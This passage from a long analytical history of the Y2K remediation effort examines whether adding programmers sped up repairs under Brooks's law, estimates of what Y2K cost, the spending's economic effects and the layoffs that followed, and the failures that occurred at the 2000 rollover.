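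The export totals don't measure how much of the later growth came from these relationships, because the e-commerce boom was also increasing demand for programmers. India's low wages and long experience of offshore work would probably have attracted many of the same customers eventually, but Y2K gave them a reason to try an Indian company sooner, on a job whose results they could test.

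## Did adding people speed the work?

Many managers tried to make up for a late start by adding programmers. Michael Schrage, a researcher at MIT's Media Lab, wrote in Computerworld's *Arrogance carries a high price in year 2000 stakes* that every company he had contacted was expanding its Y2K staff or planned to. He predicted that the extra programmers would only make the problem worse, citing Brooks's law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later."

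Fred Brooks managed the development of OS/360, the operating system for IBM's System/360 mainframes. More than 1,000 people worked on it at its peak. When Brooks (1975) introduced his law in *The Mythical Man-Month*, he warned that he was "oversimplifying outrageously". He objected to measuring a job in man-months, as if six people for two months could always replace two people for six. This works for picking cotton, where workers don't need to talk to each other, but Brooks thought it didn't work even roughly for large software projects.

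### Why a bigger team can be slower

Someone who joins a project has to learn its technology, goals and plan from a colleague, who gets less done in the meantime. *A fourth explanation to Brooks' Law* (2019) points out that newcomers may also introduce faults while they are learning, which makes more work for the team.

Communication takes more time as a team grows. A team of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of members who may need to communicate, so doubling a team from 10 to 20 raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190. If the 20 people work as two separate teams of 10, there are 90 pairs within the teams.

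Some tasks cannot be divided. Brooks compared them to pregnancy, which nobody can shorten by assigning more women. Debugging is often like this, because a program may have to get past one fault before it reaches the next.

In Brooks's worked example, three people have four months to do 12 person-months of work, but the first quarter of the job takes them two months instead of one. Nine person-months of work remain with two months to go, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the third month training them while the other two keep working. At the end of that month, five people have one month to do seven person-months of work, and they miss the deadline.

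However, training alone does not make this project later. Without the newcomers, the original three would have finished after five months. With them, the team of five needs another 7/5 = 1.4 months and finishes after 4.4. Brooks concluded that the project would be just as late as without the newcomers, because the manager also has to divide the work again, which loses some of what the team has done, and allow more time for testing. This extra work would have to reach three person-months to cancel the gain, and Brooks did not measure it. The law therefore depends heavily on how well the work divides.

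Whether adding people helps also depends on how much time is left. McConnell (1999), in *Brooks' Law Repealed?*, argued that the law holds only near the end of a project, and that most late projects are much further from the end than their managers believe. He also questioned whether added staff can be blamed when a project misses an unrealistic date, since nobody knows when it would have finished without them.

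McConnell thought a month of training was absurdly long for a project only two months old. But Y2K teams were repairing code that had accumulated over decades, so their newcomers could have much more to learn. Suppose two newcomers need one experienced programmer's full attention while they train. If training takes one month, the team loses one person-month of work, which the newcomers make up in half a month. To be of any net help, they would have to join by mid-November 1999, six weeks before the rollover. If training takes six months, they need another three months to make up the lost work and would have to join by the start of April. These figures are invented and leave out the other ways Brooks said new people slow a project, but they suggest that Y2K managers could add people usefully until fairly late.

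Later research supports part of Brooks's argument. Gote and colleagues (2022) studied more than 200 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found that productivity fell as teams grew (cited in *Oops!... I did it again*, 2025). But lower productivity per person does not necessarily make a project later. If 20 people each produce 70 percent as much as they would in a team of 10, the larger team still produces 40 percent more.

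### Repairs that divided well

Y2K repair could be much easier to divide among programmers than writing a new system. A programmer adding a windowing rule to an insurer's renewal program had little to discuss with a colleague repairing the payroll program, as long as both left the file formats alone and used the same pivot year.

By the time most companies began their repairs, Brooks had changed his mind about how much programmers should see of one another's work. On OS/360 he had given every programmer the full project workbook, which grew to more than 10,000 pages. In *The Mythical Man-Month After 20 Years*, Brooks (1995) conceded that programmers work best when they can't see inside one another's modules and know only how to connect to them. He also wrote that he had seen about half a dozen attempts to move a project from one site to another, none of them successful. Yet Y2K customers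 routinely sent code to Madras. The likely difference is that the customers sent finished programs that needed a defined repair, while the teams Brooks had watched were still designing theirs.

The best evidence on staffing comes from a simulation. *The Effect of Communication Overhead on Software Maintenance Project Staffing*, by Di Penta, Harman and colleagues, uses data from a Y2K repair at a European financial organization. The organization had divided its software into 84 work packages, averaging about 300 files each, and used an automatic tool to apply windowing. The paper expresses Brooks's argument as equations. In one of them, the time to finish a package is the work divided by the number of people, plus a fixed communication time for every pair of people. If a package would take one person 100 days and each pair adds 5 days, the equation gives these results:

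| People on the package | Days of work | Days of communication | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 50 | 5 | 55 |
| 3 | 33 | 15 | 48 |
| 4 | 25 | 30 | 55 |
| 5 | 20 | 50 | 70 |

Adding a fourth person to this package delays it. But a manager with 84 packages can give the fourth person a different one, as happened in the simulation. A computer search looked for the way to divide 46 people into teams that would finish the work soonest. With no communication overhead, one of its solutions had 6 people working alone, 11 pairs and 6 teams of three. With the highest overhead, it had 24 people working alone and 11 pairs.

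Di Penta and colleagues then varied the total staff. Going from 35 people to 46 shortened the project by 10 to 22 days, or roughly 6 to 14 percent, depending on how they modeled communication. If the work had been perfectly divisible, the saving would have been 24 percent. Adding people beyond 46 produced no significant further gain in two of the three models, and in the third it did so only when the staff reached 55.

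They ran the same simulation on a new release of another system, with 108 packages and 102 recorded dependencies between them. A team often could not start a package until another team had finished a different one, so the search had many fewer ways to divide the work. When the simulation included overhead for every pair of people, adding people stopped helping at about 15.

The simulation shows that a large Y2K repair could make use of many people if managers kept the teams very small. In the simulation, everyone starts on the first day and nobody has to train latecomers, so it doesn't directly test Brooks's law. It also assumes that all the programmers are equally skilled. The Y2K project's records listed no dependencies between packages, but some may have gone unrecorded.

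QSM's *Familiar Metric Management*, a column by a firm that sells software estimates, made a similar point around the start of 1999. Repair went faster than new development, with 40 to 60 percent more lines per person-month, and small teams could each take a small program. But some large programs could not be divided, and most companies probably did not have enough small teams.

QSM also had a formula for how much more effort a shorter schedule takes. A software project that needs 100 person-months when done as fast as possible needs only about 40 if the schedule is 30 percent longer. If the shortest possible time is 10 months, the manager can use 10 people for 10 months or about 3 people for 13. Adding people does speed the work in this case, but the manager has to more than triple the team to save three months.

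### Work that did not divide

Firms had to find out which programs they had before they could divide them among small teams. Young, the Y2K project manager, described firms that thought they had started early enough but then spent months working out what hardware and software they owned. Extra staff could search several departments at once, but they had no records to consult where firms had not kept any.

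People who understood an undocumented system were the hardest to find more of. Any time they spent explaining the code to newcomers was time they could not spend repairing it. This was the worst case of the problem Brooks described, in which experienced staff lose time to training new people. Employers avoided some of that training by reassigning their own staff and rehiring retirees who had built the systems.

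Employers also used overtime, which adds labor without adding people or communication links between them. Ten programmers who work 50 hours a week instead of 40 supply the hours of 12.5 people but have only 45 links, while a team of 13 would have 78. Tired programmers make more mistakes, so the real gain is smaller. But Young thought more than half of companies had started at least a year too late, and recalled that they made up for it with long hours.

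Managers had separated the teams, but teams whose programs shared data still had to coordinate. To widen the dates in a shared file, a team had to involve the programmers of every other program that used it. If the file went to another company, neither company could speed up the other's work by hiring more programmers.

End-to-end tests were subject to the same limit. GAO's *Social Security Administration* (2000) describes how the agency tested electronic benefit payments jointly with the Treasury and the Federal Reserve. If the Treasury's part had been late, adding programmers at Social Security would not have made the test happen sooner. According to GAO, the Defense Department's list of large exercises consisted of 36 operational evaluations, 31 major end-to-end tests and 56 large integration tests, which involved thousands of people. There was plenty of work for them, but an end-to-end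 test still could not run until every system in it was ready.

This matters because testing took up at least half of most Y2K projects. Brooks had found the same on ordinary software projects. His rule of thumb allotted one-sixth of the schedule to writing code and half to testing, split equally between testing the parts and testing the whole system. Teams could divide tests of single programs about as well as they could divide the repairs, so extra people could help with those. They could help much less with the tests of whole systems at the end, when a late project most needed to save time.

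### Delays from missing staff

In October 1998, GAO found that agencies had reported personnel delays on only six mission-critical systems, or roughly one in a thousand of the about 6,450 on the government's list early the next year. If the number of programmers had been the main limit on progress, staff shortages should have delayed many more projects.

At the Patent and Trademark Office, a system for searching and retrieving images fell three months behind because the contractor could not supply qualified staff. The office replaced the contractor, and work was progressing again when GAO reported. The State Department lost three months on a management and planning system after key contractor staff left. A three-month delay was tolerable in 1998 but would have run past the deadline in late 1999.

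The figure of six is probably too low, because GAO relied on agencies' own accounts and the agencies had not yet reached the busiest period of testing. Some reported slower recruitment or contracting but did not name any system that was late as a result. Even so, a shortage severe enough to stop the federal effort would probably have produced a higher figure.

GAO returned to the subject in September 2000. The Treasury told it that staffing had at first been a major problem, especially at the IRS, which had solved it largely through the government's incentives for keeping staff. OMB said that commercial repair tools had raised productivity enough to remove the concern about a shortage of technicians. But OMB had overseen the program and had reason to call it a success, and Young had a worse experience with tools.

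### How late starters caught up

Gartner's average for a mid-size organization to repair its mission-critical systems was thirty months, so one that started in October 1998 would have finished in April 2001. Umpleby, on a George Washington University site, cited research on why projects run late. It found that the starting date mattered far more than funding, planning or the manager's training. Yet most late starters seemed to get through the rollover without serious trouble.

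The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem concluded that countries that started late repaired their systems faster than anyone had thought possible because they could use American diagnostic tools and experience. It quoted ITAA president Harris Miller's testimony that latecomers had saved work, made fewer mistakes and false starts, and understood better which tools to use. The committee also thought forecasters had underestimated how much repair took place in the last two months of 1999.

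A hospital that wanted to know whether a monitor would fail could test it or look up the result on a website run by the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices. The site received about 317,000 inquiries between April 1998 and September 1999. Sharing results this way also avoids the communication burden that Brooks described. If 20 companies exchanged results in pairs, they would need 190 exchanges, but if each posted its results on a common site, they would need only 20 postings.

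But the evidence for a large effect is weak. Miller represented companies that sold Y2K tools and services, and the committee was partly judging the results of its own campaign to make companies share information. Neither reported how many hours early and late starters spent on comparable code. Shared test results were also more useful for commercial products, which many organizations owned, than for a bank's own COBOL programs, which no other bank had tested.

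Organizations could meet the same deadline with different amounts of checking. Social Security had recognized the problem in 1989 and had time to recheck its programs. It ran a checking tool on programs it had already certified as ready, and by July 1999 the tool had found more than 1,500 date errors in about 260 of them. The agency did not finish correcting the errors until December. An organization that began in late 1998 could report that it was ready without making such a check.

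### Smaller jobs and postponed projects

No controlled study compared late starters that added programmers with similar ones that did not, or late starters that used shared tools with those that worked alone. Several other changes happened at the same time, and any of them could have helped organizations finish.

Many organizations reduced the amount of work. In February 1999, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem said that most had started too late and that many would have to concentrate on what kept them running. QSM told its readers to drop unused programs, and to scrap bad ones and buy replacements. In November, Koskinen told the House that "not every system will be fixed" in time (International Information Programs, *Y2K Council Chairman Koskinen on Year-end Preparations*, 1999). Abroad, many organizations set their computers' clocks back, which postponed the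 repair. Others shut equipment down for the rollover. Brooks had written that trimming the task was the only feasible choice when delay was very costly.

Replacing old systems took some of the work away from organizations' own programmers. Miller (2000) told Congress that many companies had used Y2K as an opportunity to replace old systems instead of renovating them. The maker of a commercial package could repair it once for all its customers. But replacement also had risks. Young came across a system written in 1999 that still used two-digit years.

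Attention from senior managers probably made a large difference at some agencies. In January 1998 the Federal Aviation Administration had no central Y2K management and no overall repair strategy. It then set up a strong program office, and by September 1999 GAO judged its progress excellent. Anne Reed, the Agriculture Department's chief information officer, said in Nextgov's *Lessons learned* that managers acted once they realized they would be held accountable if their programs stopped. Senior managers could also find money and staff, so the effect of their attention is hard to separate from the effect of adding people.

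Young gave all the credit to employees' commitment and sacrifice. These certainly mattered, but they cannot be the only explanation, since people on ordinary software projects also work long hours and still finish late.

Young wrote that companies drafted most of their Y2K staff from their normal jobs, and that some experts spent long periods away from projects that earned money. Young was reassigned to Y2K two months before a professional exam scheduled for January 1999, and took the exam almost a year late. Managers in other departments would have fought losing their people to an ordinary project. By 1999, at least, Y2K managers could usually win that argument because everyone could see that Y2K work, unlike the other projects, could not be delayed.

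Moving staff from other projects to Y2K added people without any hiring, and staff who already knew the company needed less training. But the software they had been working on arrived a year or two late, or never. According to the Senate committee's final report, much of the spending on Y2K came out of existing technology budgets, which fits this account, but there is no count of the projects that companies postponed for it.

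## What it cost and what it left behind

Nobody kept a single account of what Y2K cost. Organizations defined the spending differently, and many had trouble separating it from ordinary maintenance and upgrades. In the best-documented American estimate, the Commerce Department's, Brown and Campbell put the total at about $100 billion between 1995 and 2001, or $365 per resident. They were confident that it would reach at least $50 billion and thought it unlikely to exceed $150 billion. The final report of the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem repeats the $100 billion estimate, so it is not independent confirmation.

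Brown and Campbell relied on two earlier estimates, one by Federal Reserve analysts and one by the market research firm International Data Corporation (IDC). The table compares these with other widely quoted figures.

| Estimate by | Amount | Date | Scope | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and Campbell | $100 billion | November 1999 | United States, public and private, 1995–2001 | Judgment based on the next two estimates |
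| Federal Reserve analysts | $65 billion | 1999 | United States, public and private, 1998–2000 | Company filings, for the business share |
| IDC | $114 billion | October 1999 | United States, information technology only, 1995–2001 | Two surveys, with 2,188 respondents |
| IDC, Project Magellan | $134 billion; $320 billion | By February 2000 | United States; world | Market research |
| Gartner | $150–225 billion; $300–600 billion | 1990s | United States; world | Consultants' estimates |
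| OMB | $8.4 billion | December 1999 | Federal government, 1996–2000 | Agencies' reports |

The Federal Reserve and IDC estimates look far apart but nearly agree once they cover the same years. IDC divided its total by year:

| 1995 | 1996 | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4.6bn | $15.5bn | $27.3bn | $31.9bn | $28.9bn | $5.2bn | $0.6bn |

IDC's figures for 1998 to 2000 add up to $66 billion, close to the Federal Reserve's $65 billion. Some of this agreement is luck. The Federal Reserve analysts thought their business figure was probably too low, but they allowed $10 billion for federal government spending over three years, more than OMB reported for five. IDC ran its surveys in the first quarter of 1999, so its later figures were partly forecasts.

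The worldwide totals are much less certain. IDC estimated $320 billion, a Newsweek journalist estimated $500 billion, and the top of Gartner's range is twice the bottom. Citi Institute's *Quantum Threat* (2026), which uses Y2K as a benchmark for the cost of replacing the world's encryption, converts $300–600 billion into roughly $600 billion to $1.1 trillion in today's money. Citi took the range from a Smithsonian museum page, while Daly (2026), in *AI Raises Specter of a Cryptographic Y2K*, attributes it to Gartner. At Citi's conversion rate of about 1.9, the Commerce Department's $100 billion would be $190 billion today.

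### A dollar a line

Many organizations budgeted by counting their lines of code and allowing the usual dollar a line for assessment, repair and testing. They counted every line, including the large majority that needed no change, because a person or a tool had to examine them all to find the dates.

An estimate by the railroad Union Pacific shows where a figure like this could come from. The company had 7,000 COBOL programs with 12 million lines of code and expected the conversion to take 200,000 hours, or 100 people working for a year. siliconindia's *What Will Happen To Y2K Programmers?* (1999) assumed that an average software professional cost $10,000 a month, including overhead. At that rate, Union Pacific's conversion would cost 100 × 12 × $10,000 = $12 million, or $1 a line. If a tenth of the lines needed changing, each changed line would cost $10.

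The rule was much less useful outside custom software. A hospital might own thousands of devices but little code of its own, and most of its costs would come from finding and checking the devices. The rule also left out new computers, contingency plans and the time staff spent questioning suppliers.

### What the totals include

The same company could honestly report very different totals for its Y2K costs, depending on what it counted. Suppose an insurer pays contractors $3 million, uses $5 million of its employees' time, buys a $4 million accounting system two years early and spends $1 million on contingency plans. Its total is $3 million if it counts only payments to contractors, $8 million if it adds its employees' time and $13 million if it counts everything.

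Employees' time was easy to leave out of cost estimates, because companies would have paid most of those salaries anyway. IDC included it, along with outside services, hardware and software, but left out legal fees and the chips in equipment other than computers. Counting only code changes would also leave out testing, which took up about half of most projects.

Contingency plans are hard to price for a different reason. A factory that stockpiled parts in December 1999 recovered most of the money by buying fewer parts in the new year, so its real cost was storage and a few weeks' interest. Brown and Campbell expected this kind of stockpiling to move some economic growth from early 2000 into late 1999, with little effect on the total.

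National totals also reflect how much each country relied on computers. By IDC's figures, the United States accounted for 42 percent of worldwide spending, while the Senate committee credited it with a quarter of the world's computer assets. These shares imply that Americans spent about twice as much per unit of computing as the rest of the world. The committee said this was because American systems were more complex and more closely connected, and because countries that started later could use American tools and experience. It also noted that some analysts thought Britain, Canada, Denmark and the Netherlands had spent about as much per person as the United States.

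### Purchases brought forward

Some of the money bought new systems that companies would eventually have needed anyway. In *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Doms cites IDC's finding that 16.5 percent of Y2K spending went on software and 10.9 percent on hardware. These shares of IDC's $114 billion come to about $31 billion. The other $83 billion paid for work by employees and outside firms.

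The cost of buying early is much less than the purchase price. Suppose a company bought $1 million of computers at the end of 1999 instead of the end of 2001. According to the official price data in Doms, computer prices, adjusted for quality, fell by 11.1 percent in 2000 and 20.6 percent in 2001. Equivalent machines would have cost about $706,000 if the company had waited. Buying early cost it $294,000 plus two years' interest, and in return it had newer computers for those two years. Software prices rose slightly over the same period, so buying software early cost less than the interest.

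How much of the $31 billion in purchases was an extra cost of Y2K depends on how soon companies would have replaced their old systems anyway. Some of the $83 billion for labor also went into installing replacements rather than fixing dates.

Y2K repairs had an economic cost even when companies paid for them from existing budgets. Brown and Campbell pointed out that the American economy was already close to full employment, so Y2K work drew people and money away from other investments. A bank that moved 40 programmers from a new lending system to date repair also lost the benefits of that system while it was delayed. None of the national estimates measures such losses directly.

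### How firms decided what to spend

Brown and Campbell compared much of the spending to insurance. A small manufacturer with many competitors could not raise its prices to cover repairs unless the others did the same. If it skipped the repairs, it could gain an advantage over rivals that had paid for them or, if it was unlucky, lose its customers. Such firms could be expected to prevent disasters and accept the risk of smaller failures.

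A company with only two or three large competitors would try to match their spending, because they could then all pass the cost on to customers. An electric utility could often recover repair costs through regulated prices but might not be allowed to raise prices after a failure, so it had good reason to fix everything.

American banks were spending more than $9 billion and the airline industry $2.3 billion, while schools and health care had spent relatively little. These figures are consistent with banks and airlines being more cautious, but they also had more computers to repair, so the totals alone do not show that they were.

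Firms also had reason to spend too little, because they would bear only part of the damage from a failure. When Air Vietnam decided not to fly on 31 December and 1 January, it lost two days of fares, but hotels and taxi drivers lost business too. Brown and Campbell thought that publicity and pressure from regulators had persuaded larger firms to spend more.

### Whether the spending paid off

If Y2K spending had been only insurance, it would have kept a firm's systems running without making the firm more productive. Researchers could test this because, although companies did not normally report technology spending separately, the Securities and Exchange Commission had required listed companies to disclose their Y2K costs.

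Anderson, Banker and Ravindran (2006), in *Value Implications of Investments in Information Technology*, compared the disclosed Y2K spending of Fortune 1000 companies, the largest US companies by revenue, with their stock market value. Among companies with similar book value and current earnings, those that spent more on Y2K were worth more on average. In industries where computers were changing how business was done, higher spending also went with higher earnings later. Anderson and colleagues argued that managers had used the deadline to install systems for doing business online with customers and suppliers.

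They also tested whether a company gained less when its competitors spent heavily too, as it would if the benefit came only from getting ahead of them. They found no evidence that it did.

These results do not prove that Y2K spending made companies more valuable. Well-run companies may have both spent more on technology and earned higher profits for other reasons. Share prices in 1999 also reflected enthusiasm for anything connected with the internet, though that enthusiasm is a weaker explanation for the link with later earnings. Tiras, Turner and Wheatley (2008), in *The Valuation Implications of Future Investments in Information Technology*, described earlier research as mixed on whether investors valued planned technology spending.

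The disclosed costs also combined repairs with new systems that companies had bought early. A repaired payroll program does the same job as before, so any productivity gain probably came from the new systems. The study is evidence against the claim that companies wasted all the money, but it does not show that repairing old COBOL made companies more productive.

### The fall in technology spending

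American businesses increased their spending on computers, software and communications equipment by 16 percent in 2000 and then cut it by almost 17 percent in 2001. Y2K was an obvious possible cause of the drop, because companies that had replaced their computers in 1999 would not need new ones for a while.

Doms found that Y2K played a minor role at best in the investment boom and bust. In 1998, when Y2K spending peaked, it accounted for an estimated $4.8 billion of the $140 billion that businesses spent on software and $3.2 billion of the $165 billion they spent on hardware, or less than 3 percent of the combined total. Kliesen (2003), in *Was Y2K behind the business investment boom and bust?*, also thought the size and timing of the spending made it an unlikely explanation.

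IDC's annual figures support them on timing. Y2K spending fell by nearly $24 billion between 1999 and 2000, but total technology investment still rose in 2000. Y2K purchases also seem too small to explain the fall in 2001. Businesses spent about $400 billion on technology in 2000, so the cut in 2001 was worth roughly $67 billion a year. Even if companies had brought forward all $31 billion of their Y2K purchases from 2001 alone, which is very unlikely, that would explain less than half of the fall.

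McCarthy gave Y2K more weight in *What Investment Patterns across Equipment and Industries Tell Us*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that calculated how much each kind of equipment added to growth in total business investment in equipment and software.

| Percentage points added to growth | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers and software | 7.4 | 5.1 | 2.6 | −0.9 |
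| Communications equipment | 1.9 | 1.6 | 2.9 | −3.9 |
| All equipment and software | 14.9 | 9.7 | 5.2 | −8.8 |

McCarthy attributed the strong spending on computers and software in 1998 and 1999 partly to Y2K and partly to the internet boom, both of which were fading in 2000. But computers and software account for only about a tenth of the fall in 2001. Communications equipment accounts for more than four-tenths, and telephone companies had bought it because they expected profits that never came. Y2K may therefore help explain the slowdown in 2000, but it explains little of the fall in 2001.

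Companies also postponed some purchases until after the rollover. Many froze their systems in late 1999, as federal agencies did, and IBM reported that its customers were slower to install its more complex systems. Doms thought these delays probably moved only a small amount of spending from 1999 into 2000.

### The teams break up

Some Y2K workers lost their jobs before anyone knew whether their repairs had worked. In November 1999 siliconindia described four or five reports of companies dismissing staff as soon as testing ended. One large firm that installed and repaired systems for other companies had laid off nearly 10,000 people, and an airline had laid off about 200, some of them because their Y2K work was over. The column did not name the companies, and the larger figure is especially hard to check.

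The argument for letting people go was that a team of 100, at $10,000 a month each, would cost $3 million to keep for the last three months of the year with little to do. For a project the size of Union Pacific's, that would add a quarter to the estimated cost of conversion. But the hardest failures were likely to arise where a company's programs connected to its networks or its suppliers' systems, and correcting them might require the people it had just dismissed. The columnist recommended telling staff early what would happen to them, since rumors could drive essential programmers to leave while jobs were still easy to find. Bonuses for staying until after the rollover were also meant to keep these programmers.

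Computerworld's *Shark Tank*, a workplace gossip column, told of a small consultancy that dismissed half its Y2K staff on 27 December, before the rollover, and the other half nine days later.

IBM handled its cuts more gently. Computerworld's *IBM lays off 1000 US services employees* reported that IBM was eliminating nearly 1,000 jobs, partly because its Y2K contracts had ended. The workers had two months on full pay to look for another job in the company, and IBM expected about half to find one. The rest would receive severance pay, six months of medical benefits and $2,500 for retraining. IBM still needed technical workers, though not necessarily the ones it was laying off, and planned to hire 15,000 to 20,000 people that year to set up websites and install software.

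Tredger (2000), writing from Johannesburg at the end of January, found that technology professionals expected no mass layoffs because companies would restart the projects they had frozen for Y2K. That expectation was reasonable in early 2000, when technology spending was still rising. No national count of Y2K layoffs exists to test it, and by 2001 dismissed Y2K workers would have been hard to distinguish from others who lost jobs in the downturn.

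Y2K work also set back the careers of many people who kept their jobs. AgileConnection's *The Y2K Bust* described employees whose managers had "volunteered" them for Y2K projects. They practiced skills that soon became obsolete and missed the chance to learn about the web. Contractors could at least charge more for such work while it lasted, but a permanent employee who repaired COBOL from 1997 to 1999 might finish with the organization's gratitude and skills that were three years out of date.

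The organizations that had coordinated the work also closed. The Senate committee disbanded on 29 February 2000, as its charter required, and the International Y2K Cooperation Center was due to close the next day. The center had been set up under the United Nations in February 1999 with World Bank money. It had helped governments share information and lessons, and the committee thought a similar body could be useful for later technology problems.

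### Inventories, documents and contacts

Organizations kept some of what their Y2K teams had learned, including the new inventories of their computers and software. The Senate committee reported that many organizations documented their legacy systems for the first time when they repaired them. A programmer changing one of those systems in 2003 could look up which files it used and which other systems depended on it, even if the whole Y2K team had left.

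Others kept new systems. The committee cited the U.S. Postal Service, which had completely renovated its information infrastructure. The committee also believed that senior executives had come to see managing computers as their own job, and that fixed schedules had made technology projects more disciplined.

Emergency services benefited too. For the rollover, emergency managers in all 50 states were on duty and in direct contact with the Federal Emergency Management Agency at the same time, the first time this had happened in anticipation of a single hazard. Many states and towns revised their disaster plans, and the agency began studying whether it could use the Y2K failure-reporting system in other emergencies.

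The committee drew up this list within two months of the rollover and had promoted the effort itself, so it was poorly placed to judge how long the gains would last. New systems and revised plans could remain useful for years with little further work. But inventories became less accurate each time someone installed a program or connected two systems, and the people who had compiled them were often the first to leave.

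## What failed, and who was on hand to fix it

The rollover fell on a Saturday, so most organizations had two days to find failures before opening for business. Many kept repair staff on site overnight.

### The night shift

In June 1999 President Clinton created an Information Coordination Center to collect reports of failures for Koskinen's council. The center worked around the clock from 30 December to 3 January, according to Nextgov's *President's Y2K council disbands* (2000). The council estimated that the center had 175 to 200 staff. These included senior officials who could have acted for their agencies in a crisis, though the center only gathered information. The Federal Emergency Management Agency had about 800 employees on duty at its headquarters and around the country, and its regional centers contacted any state that failed to report.

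GAO explained the reporting system to Congress on 27 January. Agencies, states and industry groups reported twice a day, marking their status green for normal service, yellow for reduced service and red for significantly reduced service. About 750 localities also sent reports.

Companies put extra staff on site to watch and test their main systems, and many trade associations ran their own command centers. Nobody seems to have counted these people, who probably far outnumbered the federal staff. Banks and stock exchanges spent the weekend testing their connections with one another. Federal inspectors checked government buildings and found access controls that had stopped working. In one Omaha building, the security system had frozen in the open position.

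Most of these people had a quiet weekend. On 4 January, Deputy Secretary of Defense John Hamre announced that the Pentagon was closing its operations center, which had too little significant work to do, according to the Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (2000). Route Fifty's *Agency IT chiefs exhale as systems sail into 2000* (2000) reported that the coordination center kept 30 people for the rest of the month.

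### Faults that nobody had found

Most of the failures in GAO's testimony were date faults that repair and testing had missed. The table lists some that briefly affected a service.

| System | What went wrong | Back to normal | What staff did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind-shear alerts at eight airports | Displayed an error and stopped | After 5 minutes to 2 hours 12 minutes | Restarted the computers |
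| Weather data for 13 flight service stations | Carried the year 2010 | After about 2 hours | Reloaded the software |
| Tax payments through the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago | Nearly $700,000 from 68 banks did not reach the Treasury | Overnight | Sent the money the next day, dated 3 January |
| Telephone claims for unemployment benefit | Rejected about 100 people in Florida and fewer than 50 in Kentucky | 4 January in Florida, 7 January in Kentucky | Told claimants to mail paper forms |
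| Navajo Nation police dispatch | Seven of eight servers failed | By 19 January | Dispatched officers manually |

The wind-shear systems warn of sudden changes in wind near a runway. They had no backup, so their failure could have disrupted flights if the weather had been severe.

On 3 January the agency that ran Medicare learned that a bank could not receive electronic payment files from six of the contractors that handled claims. The contractors copied the files onto diskettes and sent them by overnight mail until 6 January, when the bank corrected and tested its communications software. Hospitals and nursing homes received at least $50 million one day late, but still within the 30 days Medicare allowed.

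In Delaware, 800 slot machines shut down after reading the date as 1 January 1900, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. Martyn Thomas, who had led the consulting firm Deloitte's international Y2K services, placed them at a horse track in his lecture *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017), which contains one of the longest lists of failures. Neither the committee nor Thomas explains how long the machines were out of use or how anyone restarted them. The committee separately lists slot machines that failed on 31 December, which may be the same ones.

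### Updates left uninstalled

Some faults caused trouble even after the manufacturer had fixed them. Many small shops and mail-order firms processed credit cards with software from CyberCash. The company told customers in February 1999 that they would need a free update, but more than 7,000 merchants did not install it. After the rollover, their systems submitted the same charges repeatedly, once a day according to Thomas. A customer who spent $40 on 3 January could have three $40 charges by 5 January.

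Card companies reported the fault to financial regulators on 6 January. By then it had produced more than 470,000 duplicate charges, or about 67 per merchant. The companies refused to settle payments for affected merchants until the merchants installed the update, and by 19 January more than 5,800 had done so. A week later, two major card companies told GAO that they had corrected the vast majority of the duplicates. Programmers had finished the update almost a year before the failure, and the remaining work was to get thousands of merchants to install it.

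Medicare had similar trouble with doctors and hospitals. In the first two weeks of January, one contractor received about 11,000 claims dated 1900 or 2099, mostly from providers that had not updated their systems. The contractor corrected the dates itself until Medicare officials told it to stop, because they did not want anyone to alter a claim without the provider's agreement.

### Failures caused by repairs

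The Pentagon's own repair caused its most serious failure. *In One of Few Problems, Link to Spy Satellite Fails* (Myers, 2000) reported that a computer system at a ground station of the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, failed at 7 p.m. Eastern time on New Year's Eve. That was midnight Greenwich Mean Time, which many military systems use. The satellites kept working, but the station could not process their data.

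Technicians had tested each section of the repair separately. "They never tested them all together," Pentagon spokesman Kenneth Bacon said in Deseret News' *Pentagon downplays Y2K satellite glitch*. Testing the whole system would have meant shutting it down for a time, and officials chose to keep it running.

Accounts differ on how long the failure lasted. Myers reported a complete interruption of two to three hours. A Chicago Tribune article of 13 January, listed in the Federation of American Scientists' *January 2000 Intelligence News* (2000), described the satellites as "on the blink for days", but the Department of Defense's spokesman said the same day that the story was wrong. Murray (2000), in *Defense*, described a three-day outage. These accounts seem to disagree mostly about what counts as an outage. According to Thomas, the station lost everything for two and a half hours and then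 handled only a trickle of data from five satellites for several days. In GAO's milder account, the station also worked below its normal level until 3 January.

Hamre told reporters that the right people were on duty and had a corrective action within hours, according to USINFO (2000). But having staff on hand did not ensure that the public was informed promptly. CBS News' *Blind Eyes In The Sky* pointed out that officials repeatedly gave assurances on New Year's Eve that Y2K had affected no American defense systems.

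Repairs caused smaller failures elsewhere. In Manatee County, Florida, date repairs put wrong data on utility bills, and 20,000 customers received their bills a month late. The telephone company Ameritech had to reprint the government listings in Milwaukee's phone book because its updated software had introduced errors. Some repairs failed later. Neumann, a computer scientist who collects reports of computer failures, had a temporary fix on his mail system that broke on 1 January 2001, long before the pivot-year failures of 2020.

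### Clock faults

Many personal computers got the date wrong because they stored the century separately from the two-digit year. A battery-powered clock chip advanced the year, but the century was a number in memory, normally set to 19. If nothing changed that number to 20, the computer started up with the year set to 1900. Its operating system accepted only years from 1980 to 2099, so it reset the date to 1980.

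Thomas gives the reset date as 1 April 1980, written 1-4-1980. In American order that is January 4, the date an energy-management system in a Chicago federal building displayed after the rollover. The fault was probably the same, since manufacturers often used personal computers to control other equipment.

On many machines, the owner only had to set the date once by hand. But one version of the start-up software, from 1994 and 1995, rejected any year after 1999 and went back to 1994. No other program could override it, so the owner had to replace either the start-up software or the computer.

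A different mistake produced the year 19100, which appeared on the French weather service's maps. The programs printed "19" followed by the number of years since 1900, which had reached 100. Such errors were often only cosmetic. At British airfields, however, systems that measured runway visibility checked their dates against a master computer's at 4 a.m. and shut down when they didn't match. No one was flying at that hour, and staff soon restored the systems.

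### The Sheffield screening error

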